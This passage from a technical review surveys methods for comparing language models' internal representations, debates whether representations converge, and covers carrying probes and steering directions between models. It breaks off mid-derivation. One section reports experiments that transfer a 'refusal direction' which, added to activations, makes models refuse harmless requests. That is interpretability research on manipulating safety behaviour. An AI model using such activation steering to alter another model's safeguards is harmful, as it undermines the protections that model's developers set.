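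$$\frac{0.25+4}{1+4}=0.85,$$

barely above the 0.8 for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues proved that if the number of inputs stays fixed while width grows, the score in this set-up approaches 1 however weak the shared signal is.

Real representations are less extreme, because a few directions usually account for much of the variance. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal component, and both models have the same set of variances, the number that matters is the effective dimension

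$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

which replaces $d$ in the formula for the chance score. A 4,096-dimensional layer with an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance score of only about 0.05 on 1,025 inputs. The bias doesn't disappear in trained networks, though. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images throughout, and found that the correction needed for chance rose with width (a correlation of 0.88).

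RSA is largely free of this bias. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its chance score stayed near zero at every width, although they had expected measures based on all pairwise distances to share the bias. The bias in CKA comes from the terms that compare an input with itself, since the dot product of a vector with itself is large in any model. RSA leaves out these self-comparisons.

### Why searching over layers raises scores further

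Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models to compare, so they often compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. Even if all the pairs are unrelated, the highest score will be above the average by chance.

To see how much above, suppose that each chance score has mean $\mu$ and exceeds it by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, as a normally distributed score with standard deviation $\sigma$ would. The probability that at least one of $M$ scores does so is at most $M$ times as large:

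$$P(\text{best}\ge\mu+t)\le M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This bound drops below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the best score can rise roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 1,024 independent, normally distributed scores, the best would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers in a real model resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller.

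The increase is a multiple of $\sigma$, so it matters most when chance scores vary a lot, for example when there are few inputs. It adds to the width bias. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so raw scores can rise with model size even if the representations are no more alike. In simulations with random data, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores between models with 128 layers than between models with two.

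### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by finding out what score the same representations would get if the inputs did not correspond. Their procedure works with any similarity measure:

1. Choose the number to report, $T$. It may be the score for one pair of layers or the highest score over all pairs. Compute it on the correctly matched inputs and call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
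2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second model, so that the first model's representation of one text is paired with the second model's representation of another. Use the same shuffled order for every layer.
3. Compute $T$ again. If $T$ is a maximum, repeat the whole search over layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Sort all $K+1$ values, including $T_{\text{obs}}$, from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the value in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 191st of 201 values.
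6. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by $K+1$.
7. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

Shuffling removes only the correspondence between inputs, and preserves the width, the variances, the number of inputs and the number of layers. If the models are unrelated, the observed score is one more random draw, and it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. In the example with the shared signal, the threshold would be about 0.8, and the raw score of 0.85 would become $0.05/0.2=0.25$, the score that unlimited inputs would have given.

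In the simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured deeper models, because the calibration did not correct for the search across pairs.

The guarantee assumes that every order of the inputs is equally likely when the models are unrelated. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption because they resemble each other in every model. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep the groups intact, such as swapping whole documents.

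A simpler correction, available only for CKA, is an estimator that leaves out each input's comparison with itself. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it agreed closely with the calibrated scores. When they calibrated earlier evidence that models converge as they improve, most of the trend in CKA disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained.

A calibrated score above zero shows only that the models are not completely unrelated, which is easy to achieve when both process the same text. Even untrained networks can get high scores, because similar inputs tend to have similar representations in early layers.

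### Whether scores track what models do

If two models' outputs differ considerably, their representations must also differ somewhere, unless the last step alone accounts for the difference. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can use this to test a measure by changing a network so that it behaves differently and checking whether the similarity score changes accordingly.

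In the best-known test of this kind, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt varied the random seed, removed principal components from the representations and supplied unusual inputs, using the language model BERT and an image classifier. They then compared changes in accuracy with changes in similarity. Klabunde and colleagues report that CKA still indicated high similarity between the original and altered representations after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of representations onto the other and measures the remaining distance, generally tracked accuracy better.

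The formula for CKA explains why it can miss such changes. Suppose that a model represents the topic of a review along one direction and its sentiment along another, and that topic has ten times the variance of sentiment. A second model represents topic identically but has no information about sentiment, and uses its other direction for something unrelated. With enough inputs, CKA between them is

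$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2}\approx0.99,$$

because CKA squares the variances and so gives topic a hundred times the weight of sentiment. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5, which at least registers that one of the two directions has no counterpart. A proxy could therefore have a near-perfect CKA with a target that lacks the very property under study.

CKA can also be too sensitive. Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of representations and moved a single input's representation far away in one set. This reduced CKA almost to zero, although the classes were still as easy to separate. They could also alter a network's layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged.

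No other measure has turned out to be reliably better. When Hayne and colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers, CKA and Procrustes both tracked the effect on behaviour better than CCA did. The broadest comparison so far is ReSi, a benchmark that grew out of the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. It covers more than 20 measures and includes models of images, text and graphs. It tests how well each measure tracks differences in two models' accuracy, how often their predictions disagree, and how far their output probabilities diverge. No measure was consistently best. A version of neighbour overlap did best on average at tracking output probabilities, but it ranked anywhere from 1st to 18th depending on the models and data. Researchers therefore can't assume that a measure that worked well for one pair of models will work well for another.

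### What a high score supports

A high calibrated CKA score means that two layers arrange the tested inputs similarly along the directions in which their representations vary most. High neighbour overlap means that the two layers place many of the same inputs close together. Only a CKA of exactly 1 implies that rotating and rescaling one layer's representations of those inputs gives the other's. Lower scores are hard to interpret, even when close to 1, because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two matrices of dot products, and a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

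The choice of inputs also limits the conclusion. In photographs of faces, hair and eyes nearly always appear together, so a network that relies on hair can look similar to one that relies on eyes. Klabunde and colleagues describe experiments in which Jones and colleagues generated images that one network represented the same way as the originals, but that no longer contained such coincidences. On these images, the network's similarity to other networks dropped drastically. Similarly, if all the positive reviews in a sample are long, a model that represents length could look similar to one that represents sentiment. To support a claim about sentiment, a comparison needs reviews in which sentiment varies independently of length, topic and style.

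Even a perfect score, like other evidence about geometry, does not show that the target uses the information or computes its answer in the same steps as the proxy. Model stitching, which feeds one model's representations into another's later layers, tests part of this. A low score is not strong evidence of a difference in content either, as the example of the four reviews shows.

Similarity scores are better suited to finding corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found that CKA could reliably match layers between them, while CCA could not. Other studies have run similar tests with more measures, and no measure was consistently the best. A researcher with access to both models can use a calibrated score to choose which of the target's layers to try first with a probe from the proxy. The only way to find out whether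 the probe works there is to measure its accuracy on the target.

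## Whether representations converge as models improve

A similarity score for two open models is evidence about a closed target only if capable models tend to resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, training data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the paper compares text and images to those shadows.

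If representations converged as models improved, researchers would have a general reason to trust proxies. They could study the strongest open model available and expect a closed model of similar ability to represent the same inputs in much the same way, without comparing the two. Later work supports a narrower claim, that different models' representations increasingly match in which inputs they treat as most alike. Researchers still dispute whether the distances between inputs also converge.

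### The original argument and experiments

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of discrete events. In this world, each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell related pairs of observations from unrelated ones, in this case pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, its representation $f$ satisfies

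$$f(a)^\top f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the pair. It is high for a dog and a leash, which occur together far more often than chance would predict.

Because pictures and sentences correspond one to one, two pictures have the same pointwise mutual information as the two matching sentences. An image model and a text model therefore have the same dot products, apart from an additive constant. Subtracting each model's mean representation removes the constant, and one set of representations is then a rotation or reflection of the other. CKA would be exactly 1, and applying the same transformation to a probe would transfer it from one model to the other.

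Real observations, such as pictures and sentences, do not correspond one-to-one. Many sentences fit the same picture, and no picture quite conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs limits how closely the models can align. In addition, most language models learn by predicting the next token, not by contrasting pairs.

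Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence in real networks. First, the more tasks models are trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Second, larger models can get closer to the best possible representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large models from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways. The third cause matters most for hidden layers, because good performance alone does not determine their geometry, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks.

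In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 standard tasks each model could solve. They also found each model's ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs and measured how many of those neighbours the models shared. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. However, about 60 of the models were small networks that differed mainly in their training images, many of them synthetic. Competence probably varied with training data, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

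The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For every pair of models, Huh and colleagues took the highest neighbour overlap over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. At 0.16, two models share on average fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also report that CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models that take the same type of input.

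### Whether the trend survives calibration

Raw similarity scores can rise with a model's width and depth even if its representations have nothing in common with another model's. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions for 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores against shuffled inputs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85.

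A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours but the reverse does not hold.

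In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the calibration itself can remove a trend in CKA. The CKA score expected by chance grows with a layer's effective dimension, so when researchers calibrate the highest score over all pairs of layers, the threshold depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimension. These may not be the layers that match best on the real inputs.

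Suppose that a small language model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are

$$\frac{0.40-0.20}{1-0.20}=0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.45-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx0.21,$$

so the larger model now appears less similar to the vision model. The calibration still tests correctly whether each score is above chance. It is less suitable for ranking models whose thresholds differ.

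Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
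| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. In the other families, the threshold rose at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence, meaning convergence on all distances, not only on neighbours, remains open.

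That seems right, but the same experiments make the surviving trends look fragile. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before normalising each representation to length one. Removing the clipping changed the trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The experiments included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

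### What the models might have in common

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity mixes up two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper also compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. Each tree covers the whole data set, but the comparison depends only on which links two models have in common.

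After calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with the language model's ability, as neighbour overlap did. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match, both scores fell and both trends flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them. But at the intermediate setting, a shared link got less than half credit if its normalised length differed between the models by more than about 0.7%, so the flat trends do not rule out convergence on approximate distances.

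The evidence for global agreement is also weaker than it looks, because overlap between minimum spanning trees mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. In nearly all pairs, the models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number rises with model size.

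Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models would agree on neighbours and differ on distances. They assume that each input has a small set of attributes, the same for every model, and that a model represents the input as a weighted sum of attribute directions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in S(x)} m_i(x)\,a_i+\eta(x).$$

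Here $S(x)$ is the set of attributes, $a_i$ is the model's direction for attribute $i$, $m_i(x)$ is the weight it gives that attribute, and $\eta(x)$ is noise. If the directions are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, then

$$f(x)^\top f(x')\approx\sum_{i\in S(x)\cap S(x')} m_i(x)\,m_i(x').$$

Two inputs are close when they share many attributes. In any model that fits this description, a text about wolves will be nearer to one about dogs than to one about bridges. The exact distances depend on the weights, which can differ between models.

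Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on various models and found that the sparse features often matched better between vision and language than the original representations did, as one would expect if the common part is a set of attributes. They also offer a different reason why wider models look more alike. More dimensions leave more room for nearly orthogonal directions, which reduces interference between attributes, so some of the increase in similarity with width could be genuine.

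The noise term implies that models should agree more about things they have seen often. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern fitted noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Common words also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more meanings, so frequency may not be the only cause. Still, a proxy that matches a target well on everyday text may match it less well on an obscure subject.

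### Larger data sets and newer models

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 images are too few to test whether models agree in detail. A set that small may contain only a handful of vehicles, so a photograph of a car will often have the same nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. For one such pair of models, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. When the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the data set, the overlap remained stable. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

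Comparisons between two language models are more relevant to proxies, and here agreement remained much higher. On the same large data sets, pairs of models that took the same type of input still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also gave captions of photographs from 1,000 classes to six language models from different families and applied RSA within each class. The scores were between 0.94 and 0.98, so the models arranged even captions of the same kind of object very similarly. However, some of this agreement may come from the wording, because all six models processed identical captions.

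Shi and colleagues argue that the overlap falls at least partly because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set. A slower fall therefore indicates agreement on finer details. In their tests, doubling the number of images reduced the overlap between a vision model and a language model by about a third. The overlap fell by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seeds. Closely related models therefore seem to agree on details that distantly related ones do not.

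The trend with ability may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models and checked whether a line fitted to the older ones predicted the alignment of newer ones with a vision model. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models did not improve along with the language models, which may have limited the alignment. Even so, one cannot assume that the newest open model will be the best match for a closed one.

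### Convergence on reasoning problems

Most of this debate concerns images and captions, and none of it addresses how models use the representations they share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers 16 instruction-tuned language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems, split equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded the representation of the last token of each prompt.

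The models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. The researchers had expected the opposite if models converge on an accurate picture of reality. Among the 14 smaller models, mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved. With the two largest models included, the figures were 0.901 and 0.839. Four base models showed the same pattern, so instruction tuning did not cause it.

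These CKA scores are not corrected for chance, and with only about 200 problems in each group, the chance level could be high and may differ between hard and easy problems. Neighbour overlap is better evidence because its chance level here is at most 5%, and it too was higher on the hard problems (0.645, against 0.584 on the easy ones).

Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they devised this explanation after seeing the result. The everyday problems showed almost no difference (0.007). The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mainly from the science problems and the common misconceptions, where the gaps were 0.110 and 0.084.

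One possible cause of the similarity on hard problems is that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve. Each model would then compute something close to an average of the input, and averages of the same text tend to be similar. In the six models that Usama and Chang examined, attention was more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. They did not test whether diffuse attention causes the similarity.

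Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently, and that findings about early layers should transfer between models better than findings about late ones.

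The size of this drop is uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Even a low score in late layers would be weak evidence of different reasoning, because two models with identical outputs can have a low CKA in their last layers. These models also have different vocabularies, so their last layers must predict tokens from different sets.

Across all 800 problems, untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 versus 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training makes models less alike. Trained models may still have learned something in common, because training could replace similarity based on the surface of the text with a smaller amount based on its meaning.

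In their last experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about their own success and whether they use it. They trained a probe to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. This gain was small but fairly consistent, appearing in 78 of 91 pairs of models. It may only reflect the difficulty of the problem, which affects every model's chance of success.

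Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted success from each model's representations. This changed 1.5% of answers, but the test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test with eight models and problems that at least ten models had solved, 3% to 7% of answers changed, averaging 5.5%. Disabling a single attention head changed up to 63% of one model's answers, although disabling a whole head can cause damage unrelated to any particular piece of information.

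On the paper's interpretation, models share information about correctness without using it, but the experiment is too weak to establish this. A probe that barely beats guessing has probably found little of that information, so removing its directions would have little effect even if the model relied on the rest. Also, a model can solve a problem without representing whether it will succeed, but not without representing the problem itself, which the ablation did not target.

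### Which claims convergence supports

Convergence supports the claim about geometry better than the other four claims about a target, but only in a limited form. Two capable language models will probably represent the same texts as similar, and their representations will probably match in finer detail if the models are more closely related. Researchers have not settled whether the distances between dissimilar texts also match.

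The evidence that models share information is weaker. If two models place the same inputs near each other, both must represent whatever information determines which inputs are close, but for ordinary text that may be mostly the topic rather than the concept under study.

Two models can have similar representations and still give different outputs. In Usama and Chang's study, CKA between two models was higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

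Convergence provides no direct evidence about how models use their representations or what steps they compute. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that reliably occurs when a dog is present may also occur with certain patterns of light, or with a horse in poor lighting, and correlation alone can't determine which of these the state stands for. On the theories they draw on, what it stands for depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. Two models' representations could therefore have matching patterns of similarity but play different roles. To find out whether a direction from the proxy plays the same role in the target, researchers have to transfer it and intervene on the target's activations.

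## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

The two models' representations have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers must fit a map from one to the other before they can use a proxy's direction in the target. In the largest recent test, directions carried through such maps worked about as well as directions built in the target, as long as the map was trained on texts similar to those the direction is used on. Fitting a map requires the target's activations, so researchers cannot do this for a model available only through an API.

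### Fitting and using a map

The usual method is ridge regression:

1. Run the same $n$ texts through both models and record one vector per text from each, typically at the last token and at a similar relative depth.
2. Subtract each model's mean vector. Call the results $x_i$ for the proxy and $y_i$ for the target, and make them the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$.
3. Find the matrix $M$ that minimises

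$$\sum_i\lVert y_i-Mx_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the error in predicting the target's vectors from the proxy's. The second penalises large entries in $M$, which would otherwise fit noise. The solution is

$$M=Y^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The texts need no labels, and researchers can choose $\lambda$ by leaving out each text in turn, fitting the map on the others, and testing how well it predicts the one left out.

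Steering directions and probes need different treatment. A steering direction $d$ is a difference between two representations, so the map carries it forward to $Md$. A probe $w$ turns a representation into a score, $w^\top h$. To score the target's representations, we need a reverse map $N$ that turns them into the proxy's. The score is then

$$w^\top N h=(N^\top w)^\top h,$$

so the carried probe is $N^\top w$. If $N$ is the exact inverse of $M$, this is the formula for probes under an invertible linear map.

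Suppose that $M$ leaves the first entry of a vector alone and multiplies the second by 4. The steering direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,4)$, but the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,\tfrac14)$. The two started out identical and are now 62 degrees apart. They stay identical only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection, apart from scale. (There is an alternative for probes that are simply the difference between two class averages. One can map both averages forward and rebuild the probe in the target.)

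### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Model stitching tests a map between two networks by feeding the first network's mapped representations into the later layers of the second. In a common version, researchers freeze both networks and train the map until the joined network gives the right answers. If the joined network is as accurate as the second network alone, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information. Grant (2025) objects in *Model Alignment Search* that this tests only one direction, and that the map can use parts of the first network's representation that have no effect on that network's behaviour.

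In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together a network trained to classify plain patches of colour and one trained to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They assigned each colour a digit and trained the map between the networks on colour patches alone. The joined network classified 100% of the patches correctly, although none of them contained a digit. The digit network itself scored 99% on real digits.

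They then tried this without a first network. They generated a random vector for each class, scattered points around it, and fed these points through a map into a network trained to recognise photographs. This failed at the two earliest layers, where accuracy was below 5%. At the deeper layers, the network assigned 97% to 100% of the points to the right classes, although it recognised only 76% of real photographs.

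Smith and colleagues think this works because the representations are well clustered. A network that classifies well places the members of each class close together, whatever features it uses to tell the classes apart. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points if the layer has enough dimensions. Training the map on the correct labels therefore sends each cluster to a region that the second network classifies as that class. When Smith and colleagues added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

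Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network's representation of it nearly matches that of the image. They train the map on these artificial images so that the joined network responds to each one as the second network does on its own, then test the map on real images. The map will work on real images if both networks rely on the same features, because the second network will then also treat each artificial image like the original. If they rely on different features, the second network will respond to the artificial images as noise, and the map will learn the wrong correspondence.

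In one experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues inserted a coloured pixel into each photograph, using a different colour for each class, and one network learned to recognise objects from that pixel. A second network learned from ordinary photographs. Under standard stitching, the two networks appeared highly similar in their deeper layers, but their agreement fell to chance under the stricter test. The study tested only image classifiers.

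Ridge maps avoid part of this problem because researchers fit them to the target's activations rather than to labels, and the shared texts determine which representations are paired. But in the coloured-pixel experiment, maps fitted to activations also made the two networks look similar. The pixel and the object always appeared together, so a map could convert the representation of one into that of the other. Similarity scores can likewise confuse properties that always coincide.

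### Transfer between two sizes of the same model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family, including Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained an upward map $U$ and a downward map $D$ together, minimising

$$\lVert Uh_A-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert Dh_B-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\left(\lVert DUh_A-h_A\rVert^2+\lVert UDh_B-h_B\rVert^2\right),$$

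averaged over tokens, where A is the smaller model and B the larger. (Both maps also include a constant offset.) The last two terms penalise any change to a representation after a round trip.

As a check, they ran text through the first part of one Gemma model and the last part of the other, using the map to connect them. On their own, the small model had a next-token prediction loss of 2.52 and the large model 2.36. The combined model's loss was 2.73 going from large to small and 3.28 going from small to large. The map also worked much better in one direction than the other in Almudévar and Ortega's image classifiers.

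Chen and colleagues also carried whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a small model to a large one. They mapped each of the large model's representations down to the small model's space, applied the small model's SAE, and mapped the result back up. These steps combine into a single new SAE whose dictionary is the old one multiplied by the upward map. For Gemma, the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the carried SAE can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has. Still, in the Pythia family, training the larger model's SAE from the carried version took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, for SAEs that explained around 90% of the variance.

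Probes did better. On eight classification tasks, probes trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied to mapped representations from the 160-million-parameter model were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

To test steering, Chen and colleagues took directions that make a model answer in another language and carried them from one Gemma model to the other. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on its translation, then counted how many of the steered model's responses were in the new language. The carried directions worked on average, but their effect varied widely by language, from almost as strong as that of native directions to hardly any.

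Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general internet text, which may have contained too little of the rarer languages for the maps to learn how the two models represent them.

### A test on eleven models

Armstrong and colleagues varied the texts used to fit the map and measured how much of each tool's effect survived. They used eleven instruction-tuned models, which form 110 ordered pairs of proxy and target, and carried three tools between them:

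- **Refusal direction.** This is the average representation of 128 harmful instructions minus that of 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- **Correctness direction.** For 50 multiple-choice questions, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right one, then averaged the differences. The model's choice on a new question is the answer that lies furthest along this direction.
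- **Sentiment probe.** This is the difference between the averages of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They measured refusal and correctness by recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}.$$

For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses, and $E_0$ is that share without steering. At one strength, the targets refused 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 66% with their own directions and 45% with directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. Recovery was therefore $(45-2)/(66-2) = 43/64$, or 67%. The main results use, for each target, the lowest of five strengths at which its own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts.

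For correctness, $E$ is accuracy and $E_0$ is the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the target assigns the highest probability. Recovery is negative if the carried direction's accuracy is below $E_0$. For sentiment, Armstrong and colleagues reported accuracy directly, because recovery becomes unstable when a native probe is barely better than chance.

The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, such as mathematics, law and programming. Another version added what Armstrong and colleagues call task prompts, which are unlabelled texts of the kind each tool operates on. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. For correctness, they were the possible answers to 200 school science questions from ARC and 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For sentiment, they were 256 reviews.

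| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions, with a random proxy direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

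With task prompts, the carried probes matched the targets' own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. Random directions in the target, including ones perpendicular to the native direction, recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for 102% recovery. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs, but only 44% in the weakest run. The figures slightly above 100% reflect a difference in how Armstrong and colleagues scaled the activations. Recovery was 95% over the whole range of strengths with all the task prompts.

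With the full set of task prompts, model size and family made almost no difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one. With ordinary questions alone, average recovery ranged from 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B to 81% when it was Gemma-2-2B. Size mattered more on ARC, where even with task prompts the two smallest proxies recovered from −25% to 89%, while every larger proxy recovered at least 86%. The correctness and sentiment tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models.

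Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that different models share a mechanism. The 102% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because harmful and harmless instructions form two groups in both models. A map fitted on both groups can learn to convert the proxy's difference between them into the target's, whatever the proxy bases the distinction on. The harmless instructions also came from a different dataset than the harmful ones, so a proxy that distinguished them partly by their wording might do just as well. The 54% figure is better evidence of a shared representation, because a map fitted on ordinary questions can't learn the conversion this way.

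A researcher also does not need a proxy to find the refusal direction. Directions built in the target from the same 16 prompts per class recovered 97% of the effect, and building them requires only knowing which prompts are harmful.

Carrying probes and directions between models is more useful for correctness and sentiment, where it can replace labels. Sentiment probes carried over using ordinary questions and only ten unlabelled reviews were 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the targets' own full probes, while probes built in the targets from ten labelled reviews were 12.7 points less accurate. On ARC, the carried correctness direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions. The main direction of variation among the target's representations of the unlabelled answers, which a researcher without a proxy might try, did worse than using no direction.

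### Coverage

Why do a few extra texts matter so much? Suppose that the two models really do correspond linearly, so that $y_i=Ax_i$ for every text, apart from noise. Then $Y^\top=AX^\top$, and the formula for the ridge map becomes

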